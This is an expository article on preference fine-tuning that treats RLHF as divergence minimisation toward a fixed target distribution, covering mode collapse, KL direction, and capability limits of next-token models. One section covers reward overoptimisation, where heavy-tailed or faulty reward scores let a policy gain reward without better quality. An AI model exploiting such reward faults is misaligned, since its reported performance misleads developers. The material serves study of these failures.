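# Preference-based fine-tuning of language models as density estimation and divergence minimisation

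## What does preference-based fine-tuning do to a language model?

Preference-based fine-tuning changes how probable a language model's responses are, using people's judgments of which of two responses to the same prompt is better. It starts with a model that already produces fluent text. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used in 2022 to build InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions, and then ChatGPT. Language models are first trained to predict text from the internet, in a long stage called pretraining. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the training that follows into imitation of example answers, preference fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Preference fine-tuning is used for style and other qualities that people recognise more easily than they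 can define.

### A distribution over responses

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities depend on the prompt and on the tokens so far. Multiplying them along a response, up to and including the token that marks the end, gives the probability of the whole response:

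π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · π(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, y is a response of m tokens, and π is the model, called the *policy* in reinforcement learning. The *reference model*, π0, is the model before preference fine-tuning. Since the prompt is usually fixed, we write π(y) for π(y | x).

Pretraining makes π(y) an estimate of how typical a text is, so a high probability means that the text is typical, not that it is correct (Aboulalaâ, 2026, *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. A developer wants the model to contain information about the misconception, but not to assert it in half of its answers. Text from the internet cannot settle which half to keep, so the developer uses human judgements to decide.

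As a running example, suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, and the less probable a response is under the reference model, the more people like it. The reward r is a number that measures how good a response is.

| Response | Reference probability π0 | Reward r |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 |

### The standard procedure

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the InstructGPT recipe, which is still the template. They first trained GPT-3 to imitate example answers to about 13,000 prompts, which produced the reference model. They then sampled four to nine responses to each prompt in a larger set and had a team of about 40 contractors rank them. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 comparisons.

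The next step is to fit a *reward model*, a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. Fitting it requires an assumption about how such numbers produce choices, and the usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r(y₁)) / [exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂))] = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Only the difference between the two rewards matters, and that difference is the logarithm of the odds. In the toy case B beats A with probability σ(1) = 0.731, and C beats A with probability σ(2) = 0.881.

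The Bradley–Terry formula belongs to a family of choice models. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers first used such models to describe how people tell sensory stimuli apart and how they choose a means of transport in a city. Suppose that each time someone compares two options, the perceived value of each is its reward plus a random error. If the errors are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve, common in the statistics of extremes), the probability of each choice is exactly the one the formula gives. Under this model, people sometimes contradict themselves and one another, more often when the rewards are close. This happens in practice. For example, Ouyang and colleagues' labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If two people chose independently and with the same odds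 on every pair, that rate would imply a probability of about 0.84 of picking the higher-reward option and a reward gap of roughly 1.6, though real pairs vary from obvious to nearly tied.

Developers fit the reward model by maximum likelihood, so each comparison contributes a loss of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)). With the toy rewards, the loss is 0.127 when C wins over A and 2.127 when A wins. Training adjusts the rewards to minimise the average loss over the data. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the loss, so Ouyang and colleagues shifted theirs to give the contractors' example answers a mean reward of zero. In a cross-validation test, their reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices of labelers whose data they had trained on and 69.6% of the choices of held-out labelers. These figures are better than they look, because the labelers often disagreed with each other.

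Last comes the policy. Starting from π0, training searches for the π that maximises

J(π) = (average of r(y) over responses y drawn from π) − β · KL(π || π0)

The second term contains the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, here the average of log(π(y)/π0(y)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the policy equals the reference model and positive otherwise. The constant β sets how much reward the objective gives up per unit of divergence. Three policies for the toy case show how it works, with natural logarithms:

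| Policy (A, B, C) | Average reward | KL from reference | J at β = 1 | J at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.7 | 0 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| A and C swapped (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) | 1.3 | 0.275 | 1.025 | 1.273 |
| Always C (0, 0, 1) | 2.0 | 1.609 | 0.391 | 1.839 |

At β = 1, always answering C scores worse than leaving the model unchanged, and the swapped policy beats both. At β = 0.1, always answering C beats the other two, and with no penalty it is the best of all possible policies. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this outcome "distribution collapse" and stress that even a flawless reward and a perfect search would lead to a model with one answer. Most developers also have a more practical reason for the penalty: a reward model is accurate only on text like the text it was trained on. Rafailov and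 colleagues give both this and variety in the responses as reasons for keeping the policy close to the reference.

Ouyang and colleagues optimised the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that draws responses from the current policy, scores them, and moves probability in small steps towards those that scored well. Because log(π(y)/π0(y)) is a sum with one term per token, they could subtract the penalty token by token. Labelers preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. The objective for the final InstructGPT models had an extra term that raised the probability of ordinary pretraining text, to reverse losses on standard language benchmarks. J omits that term, so theorems about J describe InstructGPT only approximately.

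Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a popular shortcut that trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues replace the reward in the comparison loss with β · log(π(y)/π0(y)). This works because the true reward differs from that expression only by a term that is the same for every response to a prompt, and subtracting the loser's reward from the winner's cancels this term.

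### Entropy, cross-entropy and the two directions of KL

The KL divergence measures how far apart two distributions are, but the answer depends on which of them comes first. Let p be a target distribution and q a model of it. The *entropy* of p is the average of −log p(y) when y is drawn from p, and it measures how spread out p is. The reference model in the toy case has entropy 1.03, close to the maximum of log 3 = 1.10 for three responses. The *cross-entropy* replaces the logarithm of p by that of q while still drawing y from p:

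H(p, q) = −Σ p(y) log q(y) = H(p) + KL(p || q)

The expected cross-entropy of a model q on samples from p is H(p) + KL(p || q), where H(p) is the entropy of p. It is lowest, at H(p), when q matches p exactly. Since H(p) does not depend on the model, minimising cross-entropy is the same as minimising KL(p || q). Pretraining and imitation of example answers both do this, with the data distribution as the target p.

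The *forward* KL, KL(p || q), is an average over samples from the target p, and the *reverse* KL, KL(q || p), is an average over samples from the model q. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) uses these names for a student model that learns to match a teacher, so its forward KL averages over the teacher's distribution and its reverse KL averages over the student's. Usage varies, and Zeng and colleagues apply "forward" to KL(π || π0), the penalty in RLHF, which averages over the policy's own samples and measures distance from the reference model, not from a target.

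Two responses are enough to show how much the direction matters. Let the target p give each of them probability 0.5, and let the model q give them 0.999 and 0.001. Then

KL(p || q) = 0.5 · log(0.5/0.999) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.001) = 2.76

KL(q || p) = 0.999 · log(0.999/0.5) + 0.001 · log(0.001/0.5) = 0.69

Half of the target's samples are a response that the model almost never produces, and each of them contributes log 500, or about 6.2, to the forward average. The model's own samples almost never include that response, so it has little effect on the reverse average. If the model's probability for it drops from 0.001 to one in a million, the forward KL rises to 6.21 and the reverse KL stays at 0.69. In the limit the forward KL is infinite, while the reverse KL is log 2. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning diffusion models, concludes that under reverse KL a policy can collapse onto one mode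 "without penalty". That is a little too strong, since the penalty here is limited to log 2 but isn't zero. The missing response adds nothing to the reverse KL, but its probability moves to the other response, which then has more than the target gives it.

Which divergence is larger depends on which distribution is the target. If the two distributions are swapped, so that the target is lopsided and the model is even, the two values also swap, and the reverse KL is now 2.76. It is large because half of the model's responses have almost no probability under the target. Forward KL heavily penalises a model for omitting responses that the target produces, whereas reverse KL heavily penalises it for producing responses that the target almost never does.

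### Weights with an unknown sum

An *unnormalised distribution* is a set of non-negative weights, one for each response, whose sum is unknown. In the toy case, with exp(r(y)) as the weight, A has weight 1, B has 2.72 and C has 7.39. From the weights alone, we know that C is 7.39 times as probable as A. To get probabilities, we divide each weight by the sum of all the weights, called the *normalising constant* Z. Here Z = 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665. The Bradley–Terry formula doesn't use Z, because it divides one weight by the sum of only two. The probability that B is preferred to A is 2.72/(2.72 + 1) = 0.731, as before.

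The sum is easy to compute over three responses, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are roughly 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of a hundred tokens, by Aboulalaâ's count, which is too many for any computer to go through. A language model avoids this problem for its own probabilities by normalising one token at a time. Each step sums over only 50,000 options, and the product of the resulting token probabilities is a proper distribution over whole texts. The weights in RLHF are reference probabilities multiplied by exp(r(y)/β). They don't come with next-token probabilities, because the reward model scores only complete responses. Rafailov and colleagues note that even estimating the sum of these weights, Z, takes a lot of computation.

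### Two readings of one objective

Korbak and colleagues argue that the reward and the reference model in J together define a fixed distribution over responses, and that training fits the policy to that distribution. J is usually read differently: the reward measures how good a response is, the policy is trained to maximise it, and the KL term limits how far the policy moves from the reference model. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) also treats the preceding step, learning the reward, as fitting a distribution. It shows that, if annotators choose as the Bradley–Terry formula assumes, fitting a reward to their comparisons amounts to estimating a probability distribution that underlies their choices.

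Treating fine-tuning as approximating a target distribution, rather than maximising reward, changes what counts as a failure, although the data and the training stay the same. A policy that always answers C is ideal if reward is all that matters, but it is a poor fit to any target that gives A and B substantial probability. This view also raises questions that are hard to state in terms of reward. What can we prove about a trained policy, given that it approximates a known target? How much of that target can we recover from pairwise comparisons, each of which records only which of two responses somebody preferred? Which of the many theorems about models trained by cross-entropy still apply when the training objective is an average over the policy's own samples?

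## Why is maximising reward with a KL penalty the same as approximating a fixed distribution?

The objective J is an average reward minus a penalty. Both terms are averages over responses drawn from the policy, so we can combine them into one average. That average equals a constant minus a KL divergence between the policy and a distribution that stays fixed throughout training.

### The identity and its proof

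Give every response the weight π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β), and let Z be the sum of the weights. The target distribution is

p(y) = π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

It depends on the reference model, the reward and β, but not on the policy. For any policy π,

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π0(y)]

= −β Σ π(y) { log[π(y) / π0(y)] − r(y)/β }

= −β Σ π(y) log{ π(y) / [π0(y) exp(r(y)/β)] }

= −β Σ π(y) log{ π(y) / [Z p(y)] }

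= β log Z − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / p(y)]

= β [log Z − KL(π || p)]

The second line factors −β out of both sums. The third uses the fact that r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β). The fourth replaces the weight with Z · p(y), and the fifth moves log Z out of the sum, which works because the probabilities π(y) add up to 1. The proof requires only that Z be finite. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives the same argument in reverse, starting from log[π(y)/p(y)], averaging over π, and arriving at J.

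In the toy case with β = 1, the weights of A, B and C are 0.5, 0.815 and 1.478. Their sum is Z = 2.793, so the target is (0.179, 0.292, 0.529) and the highest possible J is log Z = 1.027. The unchanged reference model has J = 0.7 and a KL divergence of 0.327 from the target, which fits the identity because 1.027 − 0.327 = 0.7. The policy that swaps the probabilities of A and C, (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), reached J = 1.025 earlier because its divergence from the target is only 0.002.

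GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025; ICLR 2026) that the equivalence also holds for gradients, up to a constant factor. Since log Z does not depend on the policy, the gradient of J is −β times the gradient of KL(π || p). At every stage of training, a small step that increases J therefore also moves the policy closer to the target.

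Real training follows this gradient only if the code implements the penalty correctly, and much of it does not. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compares four ways of including the penalty. Subtracting log(π/π0) from the reward token by token, as Ouyang and colleagues did for InstructGPT, gives the right gradient on average. The other three give a biased one. One of these, used in GRPO, a popular alternative to PPO, puts an estimate of the penalty directly into the loss. The estimate is correct on average, but automatic differentiation does not account for how the sampled tokens depend on the policy. The resulting gradient is, on average, that of KL(π0 || π) at each token, the divergence in the opposite direction.

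Shah and colleagues trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. The unbiased version was stable and produced better models, on mathematics and on science questions outside the training task. Of the biased versions, one collapsed, another was unstable, and GRPO's stayed stable. In a GRPO-style run, p only approximately describes the distribution that training moves towards.

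### The target as a Bayesian posterior

Korbak and colleagues interpret p as the result of Bayesian updating. The reference model is the prior, exp(r(y)/β) is the evidence in favour of response y, and p is the posterior. They make this precise for β = 1 and rewards that are never positive. Then exp(r(y)) lies between 0 and 1, and one can treat it as the probability that y is acceptable. In their example, r(y) is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive. Bayes' rule gives the distribution of the reference model's responses, given that they are acceptable:

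P(y | acceptable) = π0(y) exp(r(y)) / P(acceptable)

This is p, and Z is the probability that a random response from the reference model is acceptable.

The toy rewards are positive, but subtracting 2 from each makes them at most zero and leaves p unchanged. The acceptance probabilities are then 0.135 for A, 0.368 for B and 1 for C. Of the reference model's responses, 37.8% are acceptable, and among those the shares of A, B and C are 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529.

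J also has a standard name in this framework. For any policy, Jensen's inequality gives

log P(acceptable) ≥ (average of r(y) over π) − KL(π || π0)

The right-hand side is J at β = 1. Statisticians call it the *evidence lower bound*, and maximising it over a family of tractable distributions is *variational inference*, a common way to approximate posteriors that are impractical to compute. By the identity, the gap between the two sides is KL(π || p).

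Because exp(r/β) is exp(r) raised to the power 1/β, training at β = 0.1 amounts to conditioning on ten independent verdicts that all found the response acceptable, which places a lot of confidence in one reward score. When the reward comes from pairwise comparisons, "acceptable" is a hypothetical event that nobody observed. Comparisons determine rewards only up to an additive constant, so they don't determine the acceptance probabilities, but the constant doesn't affect p.

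The Bayesian view is useful in practice because it splits fine-tuning into two problems, choosing a target distribution and approximating it. A developer can choose a bad target, for instance because the reward model is wrong, or choose a good one and fail to approximate it. Korbak and colleagues note that the choice of target doesn't commit anyone to reinforcement learning. A developer could also leave the reference model unchanged and discard unacceptable samples when using it.

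They go further and argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for the task. They argue that the divergence must account for the success, because maximising reward without one leads to degenerate models, whereas methods that minimise a divergence without being reinforcement learning work well. The identity can't settle this, because it makes the two descriptions equivalent for J. The contrast also depends on β, because a perfect divergence minimiser is nearly degenerate too when β is small. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024), a doctoral thesis, makes the safer claim that RLHF is a special case of matching a distribution. Many targets and divergences do not correspond to any KL-penalised reward.

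Korbak and colleagues also list a finding that their view had not explained. In 2022, Bai and colleagues found that average reward grows roughly in proportion to the square root of KL(π || π0) during RLHF training. The shape of the target explains part of this. If rewards are normally distributed under the reference model with standard deviation s, moving from π0 to p raises the average reward by s²/β, and the divergence from the reference model is s²/(2β²). The gain is therefore s times the square root of twice the divergence, for every β. But this describes the optimal policies for different values of β, and a policy partway through a single run need not be one of them.

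The objective is older than RLHF. Natasha Jaques and colleagues used it in 2017 to fine-tune sequence models, under the name KL control. Korbak and colleagues place it in a wider framework called *control as inference*, which treats choosing actions as inferring what an agent would do, given that it does well. Language is an easy case for this framework. In general, an action's consequences are partly random, so conditioning on success can produce a target that depends on luck the agent can't control. When a language model chooses a token, the only consequence is that the token is added to the text, so some policy matches p exactly. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, class distributions like p as residual energy-based models, in which a base distribution is multiplied by the exponential of a negative energy. Here the energy is −r(y)/β.

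### What the identity guarantees

KL(π || p) is zero when π equals p and positive otherwise, so the target p is the only distribution that maximises J.

The target gives no probability to responses that the reference model cannot produce, because their weight is zero. A policy that can produce one has an infinite KL penalty. Language models give few responses a probability of exactly zero, so in practice a rare response needs enough extra reward to offset its rarity. If one response is e⁵⁰ times less probable than another under the reference model, it is more probable under the target only when its reward is higher by more than 50β.

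Every response that the reference model can produce keeps some probability, as long as β is above zero and rewards are finite. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives this as a corollary and concludes that the trained generator "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution". Without the penalty, the best policy always gives the response with the highest reward. If several responses tie, every mixture of them is equally good, including those that leave most of them out. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the pressure to collapse comes from maximising average reward, and that the KL term only opposes it. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, which leads to a policy that produces outcomes in proportion to their reward.

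Training never finds the exact maximum, so it matters what a near miss implies. By the identity, the shortfall of any policy is

J(p) − J(π) = β · KL(π || p)

A policy within ε of the best possible J is therefore within ε/β of the target in reverse KL. Pinsker's inequality converts this into *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of responses:

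TV(π, p) ≤ √(KL(π || p)/2) ≤ √(ε/(2β))

With ε = 0.02 and β = 0.1, the KL divergence is at most 0.2 and the total variation distance is at most 0.32. So if the target gives truthful answers to a prompt 90% of the time, the policy does so at least 58% of the time.

The bound weakens quickly as β falls. At β = 0.01 the same shortfall allows a KL divergence of 2, and Pinsker's inequality then gives only the trivial bound that the total variation is at most 1. Suppose the target splits its probability evenly between two groups of responses, and the policy matches the target's relative probabilities within one group but never produces the other. The KL divergence is log 2, so this policy falls short of the best J by 0.069 at β = 0.1 and by 0.0007 at β = 0.001. The smaller shortfall would be hard to detect in a noisy estimate of J, even though the policy omits responses that hold half of the target's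 probability.

### How peaked the target is

None of these guarantees means that the target is diverse. Z cancels when we divide one target probability by another:

p(a)/p(b) = [π0(a)/π0(b)] · exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

Differences in reward therefore turn into exponential differences in probability. The toy case shows how quickly this happens as β falls:

| β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.465 | 0.308 | 0.227 |
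| 2.18 | 0.339 | 0.322 | 0.339 |
| 1 | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 |
| 0.5 | 0.037 | 0.163 | 0.801 |
| 0.1 | 0.000000005 | 0.00007 | 0.99993 |

At β = 0.1, every response has a nonzero probability, but a user would have to ask about 15,000 times to expect one answer other than C.

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that ordinary settings produce targets of this kind, so even a perfect optimiser would return a model whose responses vary little. They call β = 0.001 a common choice. With that value, if two responses are equally probable under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, the one with the higher reward is e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³, times as probable under the target.

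When two responses have the same reward, as correct answers to a mathematics problem usually do, the exponential equals 1 and the ratio stays what it was under the reference model. Lowering β doesn't help a rare correct answer catch up with a common one. When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, there is at most one positive β at which the two responses are equally probable, namely

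β = (r(b) − r(a)) / (log π0(a) − log π0(b))

For A and C in the toy case, this gives 2.18. GX-Chen and colleagues tested the formula in a simulation with 100 possible outputs. It predicted that the policy would switch from a common output with reward 0.75 to a rarer one with reward 1 at β = 0.132, and the switch occurred between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10, the two nearest values they show.

Their test on a language model is less clear-cut. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to output a random integer, either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either answer in the right format. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all runs but one ended up giving a single answer. It was usually 1, the answer that the untrained model preferred. The target accounts for this preference, but since both answers earn the same reward, it should contain them in the same ratio as before training. It doesn't explain why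 the other answer disappeared, let alone why some runs settled on 2. A likely explanation is that J only weakly favours the target when β is small. Most of their runs used values between 0.001 and 0.03, at which dropping one of two equally probable answers lowers J by at most 0.02, so chance fluctuations in training could easily remove it. The experiment thus shows both a poor target and a failure to approximate it.

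GX-Chen and colleagues propose repairing the target by changing the reward. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), selects all responses whose reward is above a threshold and picks as the anchor, z, one that is common under the reference model. Each selected response y then receives the reward r(z) + β · [log π0(z) − log π0(y)]. The extra term cancels the influence of the reference model, so all selected responses are equally probable under the new target. In the toy case with β = 1 and a threshold of 1, B is the anchor, C's reward falls from 2 to 1.41, and the target becomes (0.235, 0.383, 0.383). However, MARA no longer distinguishes between good responses and the best ones.

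With MARA, many runs of the integer task gave 1 and 2 about equally often. The gains were smaller on open-ended chat prompts. MARA scored 1.45 on a reward model not used in training, against 1.32 for GRPO, and averaged 4.14 clearly different answers per prompt, against 3.96, with standard errors of about 0.24. In a drug-design task, it found an average of 6,834 distinct high-scoring molecules, compared with 6,569 for the standard method. The evidence that changing the target restores variety is strong in the toy tasks and modest in the realistic ones.

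### Distance from the reference and distance from the target

Two different divergences appear in the identity. KL(π || π0) is the penalty, which the developer writes into the objective. KL(π || p) is what training minimises as a result. They can move in opposite directions:

| Policy (A, B, C) | KL to reference | KL to target, β = 1 | KL to target, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0 | 0.327 | 11.39 |
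| A and C swapped (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) | 0.275 | 0.002 | 5.67 |
| Always C (0, 0, 1) | 1.609 | 0.637 | 0.00007 |

Confusing the two leads to a common argument about diversity. Textbooks describe reverse KL as "mode-seeking" and forward KL as "mass-covering", so it seems natural to blame the reverse KL in J for collapse and to penalise KL(π0 || π) instead. GX-Chen and colleagues show that reversing the penalty does something else: it changes the target. The best policy is then

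π(y) = β π0(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a constant above the highest reward that makes the probabilities add up to 1. At β = 0.1 the toy case gives (0.025, 0.029, 0.946), which is less extreme than before but still dominated by C. Nor is training with this penalty equivalent to minimising a forward KL to any fixed distribution, except in trivial cases, so the textbook intuition about forward KL doesn't carry over.

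*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) blames the other divergence, KL(π || p), arguing that minimising it makes the policy concentrate on single modes and that KL(p || π) would be ideal if one could sample from p. The paper approximates KL(p || π) by comparing the policy with the target only within small groups of sampled responses. GX-Chen and colleagues reply to arguments of this type that a sufficiently flexible model reaches the same target whichever direction it minimises. Both can be right, since the direction matters when the model cannot represent the target or when training stops early, and the integer experiment suggests that early stopping is common. But if the target itself has one peak, minimising KL(p || π) will reproduce that peak. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) likewise concludes that neither direction of the penalty, nor a symmetric combination of the two, prevents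 a model from settling on a single problem-solving strategy.

### Rewards with heavy tails

So far Z has been finite, as it always is when the number of possible responses is finite. Z can be infinite if rewards are idealised as having no upper bound, and this case illustrates what can happen when a few responses have enormous rewards. A reward is *heavy-tailed* under the reference model if, as t grows, the probability of a reward above t shrinks more slowly than exp(−at) for every positive a. Z is then infinite for every β, because it is at least exp(t/β) · P(r > t) for every t, and this product grows without limit. As a result, there is no target distribution and J has no maximum.

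Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a more troubling version of this. If the reward is heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model. One such policy raises the total probability of responses with a reward above t to c/t, for some constant c. Suppose P(r > t) = 1/t³ and c = 10. At t = 1,000, this adds about 15 to the average reward, with a KL divergence of 0.15. At t = 1,000,000, it adds the same amount, with a KL divergence of 0.0003. If instead P(r > t) = exp(−t), which is not heavy-tailed, the average reward rises by about 10, and the KL divergence stays close to 10 however large t is.

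Such rewards may be errors. Kwa and colleagues write the measured reward as true value plus error. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value is not, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high reward while its responses are no better than the reference model's. If both are light-tailed and independent, and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the optimal policy grows without limit as β approaches zero. Independence is a strong assumption. In one of their counterexamples, errors occur only on responses of middling value, so selecting for an extreme reward selects middling responses. They suspect that this kind of dependence explains why stronger optimisation lowered true quality in experiments by Gao and colleagues in 2023.

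Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two open reward models and found them mostly consistent with light tails, although one set of scores, for random text, was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would raise the KL divergence by 13.35 and the reward by about 0.02. But they did not search every sequence, and a finite set of responses can cause a similar failure without being heavy-tailed in the strict sense. If the toy case had a fourth response with an initial probability of one in a billion and, through a fault in the reward model, a reward of 30, the target at β = 1 would give it 99.97% of the probability. A policy that matched this target perfectly would be useless, because it would almost always produce that response.

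Since 2024 there has been a partial answer. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace the KL penalty by a Rényi divergence of order α > 1:

D(π || π0) = (1/(α − 1)) · log Σ π0(y) [π(y)/π0(y)]^α

Because of the power α, large ratios greatly increase the Rényi divergence even when they affect few responses. In the example with P(r > t) = 1/t³, the KL divergence fell from 0.15 to 0.0003 as t grew, whereas the Rényi divergence of order 2 rises from 11.5 to 18.4. Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting this divergence also limits the gain in average reward if the tail shrinks at least as fast as exp(−(t/K)^θ) for some positive K and θ. That includes many heavy tails but not power laws such as 1/t³. For power laws with a finite variance, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a cruder limit on the gain, which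 is the standard deviation of the reward times √(exp(D) − 1), where D is the divergence of order 2.

These results limit how far the measured reward can rise, but true quality could still fall by any amount. Changing the penalty also changes the target distribution. Dai and Du show that only KL produces an exponential family, and that related divergences produce power laws. Under the Rényi constraint, the best policy is proportional to π0(y) · (r(y) − t)^(1/(α−1)) for rewards above a threshold t, and zero below it, so responses are no longer guaranteed to keep some probability.

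Zhang and colleagues' experiments support the theory under artificial conditions. They made a reward model heavy-tailed by raising its scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping their sign, then used it to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model. With the KL penalty, higher training reward did not reliably come with a higher score from a stronger reward model. With Rényi penalties of higher order, the two rose together more consistently. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that ordinary reward models have such tails.

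Two earlier papers, *Correlated Proxies* (2024) and *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024), recommend a closely related penalty, the chi-squared divergence, which equals exp(D) − 1, where D is the Rényi divergence of order 2. Developers could also cap the reward, which removes the heavy tail, although Kwa and colleagues warn that a cap distorts the objective wherever extreme outcomes matter, as in trading shares. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations in 2026 still use the KL penalty, and many of the proposed alternatives disappeared by the next generation of models.

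## What happens when the model cannot represent the target?

The identity J(π) = β [log Z − KL(π || p)] holds for every policy, so it also applies when a network can produce only some distributions. The best of these by J is the one closest to the target p in reverse KL. If the network cannot produce p, the model is *misspecified*, and training cannot bring the divergence to zero. The direction of the divergence then determines which parts of the target the policy keeps.

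### The target, one token at a time

To generate p exactly, a policy must give each token the probability that p gives it, considering the text so far. Adding up the weights of all responses that begin with a text s followed by a token t gives

p(t | s) = π0(t | s) · V(s, t) / V(s)

V(s) is the average of exp(r(y)/β) over the reference model's completions of s, and V(s, t) is the same average after t is appended to s. The policy must therefore account for how well the possible endings would score before it generates them.

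The simplest case is a *filtered model*, which is the reference model conditioned on its output passing a yes-or-no test. V is then the probability that a completion passes. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) uses a ban on the word "bad" to show why obvious shortcuts fail. Fine-tuning on responses without the word never brings its probability to exactly zero, because the network's last step, the softmax, gives every token a positive probability. Deleting the word from the vocabulary at each step and rescaling the other probabilities enforces the ban, but produces a different distribution from the filtered model's. Suppose the reference model starts half of its responses with "very" and half with "rather", and "bad" follows 90% of the time after "very" and 10% of the time after "rather". Of all its responses, 5% start with "very" and pass,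 and 45% start with "rather" and pass. The filtered model therefore starts with "very" 10% of the time, whereas deleting "bad" leaves that figure at 50%.

V is easy to compute for two-word responses. For long responses, it is a sum over an enormous number of possible endings, and there may be no faster way to compute it. According to *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025), even the probability that a text of a given length ends in the word "love" is intractable to compute for next-token models in general.

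### A filtered model that no feasible network matches

Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021) prove in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* that there are targets no next-token model of feasible size can represent. Their proof uses the satisfiability problem (SAT), the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true or false to the variables in a logical formula makes the formula true. Checking a proposed assignment is quick, but nobody knows a fast method that finds a satisfying assignment for every formula that has one.

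The distribution covers binary strings that consist of an encoded formula followed by an assignment that satisfies it. A valid string of n symbols has weight (1/3)ⁿ⁺¹, and every other string has weight zero. This is a filtered model with a very simple reference, which emits 0, 1 or an end marker with probability 1/3 each. The test checks whether the assignment satisfies the formula.

The next-symbol probabilities, however, are hard to compute. Adding a new first variable A to any formula φ gives the formula "φ or not A". Setting A to false always satisfies this new formula, but setting A to true satisfies it only if the other variables satisfy φ. After the new formula, the filtered model can therefore continue with 1, for "A is true", only if φ has a solution. A network that correctly computed the probability of 1 for every such formula would solve SAT.

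Lin and colleagues assume that NP ⊄ P/poly, which means that no polynomial-time computation solves SAT for all formulas, even with the help of stored information whose size grows polynomially with the length of the input. The stored information corresponds to the trained parameters and may come from any source, including unlimited data and computing power. Under this assumption, the number of parameters a next-token model needs to match the filtered model on strings of up to n symbols grows faster than any polynomial in n. Kim and colleagues prove a version for filtered models under the weaker and better-known assumption that P ≠ NP, but their result rules out only a single network that handles all lengths.

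Approximating the target doesn't avoid the problem if the approximation must be good everywhere. Lin and colleagues also construct a distribution whose nonzero next-symbol probabilities no feasible model can estimate to within a constant factor for every text. But these are worst-case results. In their SAT example, the reference model produces a string of n or more symbols with probability (2/3)ⁿ, so a table of the short strings would come close to the filtered model in total variation. The failures occur on particular long formulas, which matter when a user submits one as a prompt. Lin and colleagues leave open whether most sets of strings that are easy to check cause the same difficulty.

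They also describe a kind of model that avoids this limit by writing hidden symbols before its visible output. Such a model can generate exactly the valid strings, for example by choosing an assignment first and then writing a formula that the assignment satisfies. Today's reasoning models also write intermediate text, but when a user asks for a solution, the formula is already fixed, so the model cannot start from an assignment of its choice. A polynomial number of reasoning tokens is still a polynomial amount of computation, so under the same assumption these models cannot solve every formula either.

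### Is the assumption still standing?

AI systems settled several old questions in complexity theory in the autumn of 2026, and one of the results concerns SAT directly. In October, OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which said that 3-SAT, a restricted form of SAT, takes time 2^(cn) for some positive constant c, where n is the number of variables. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on a blog about the field, Lance Fortnow gives the running time of the new algorithm on a formula with m clauses:

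(n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n log log n / √(log n))

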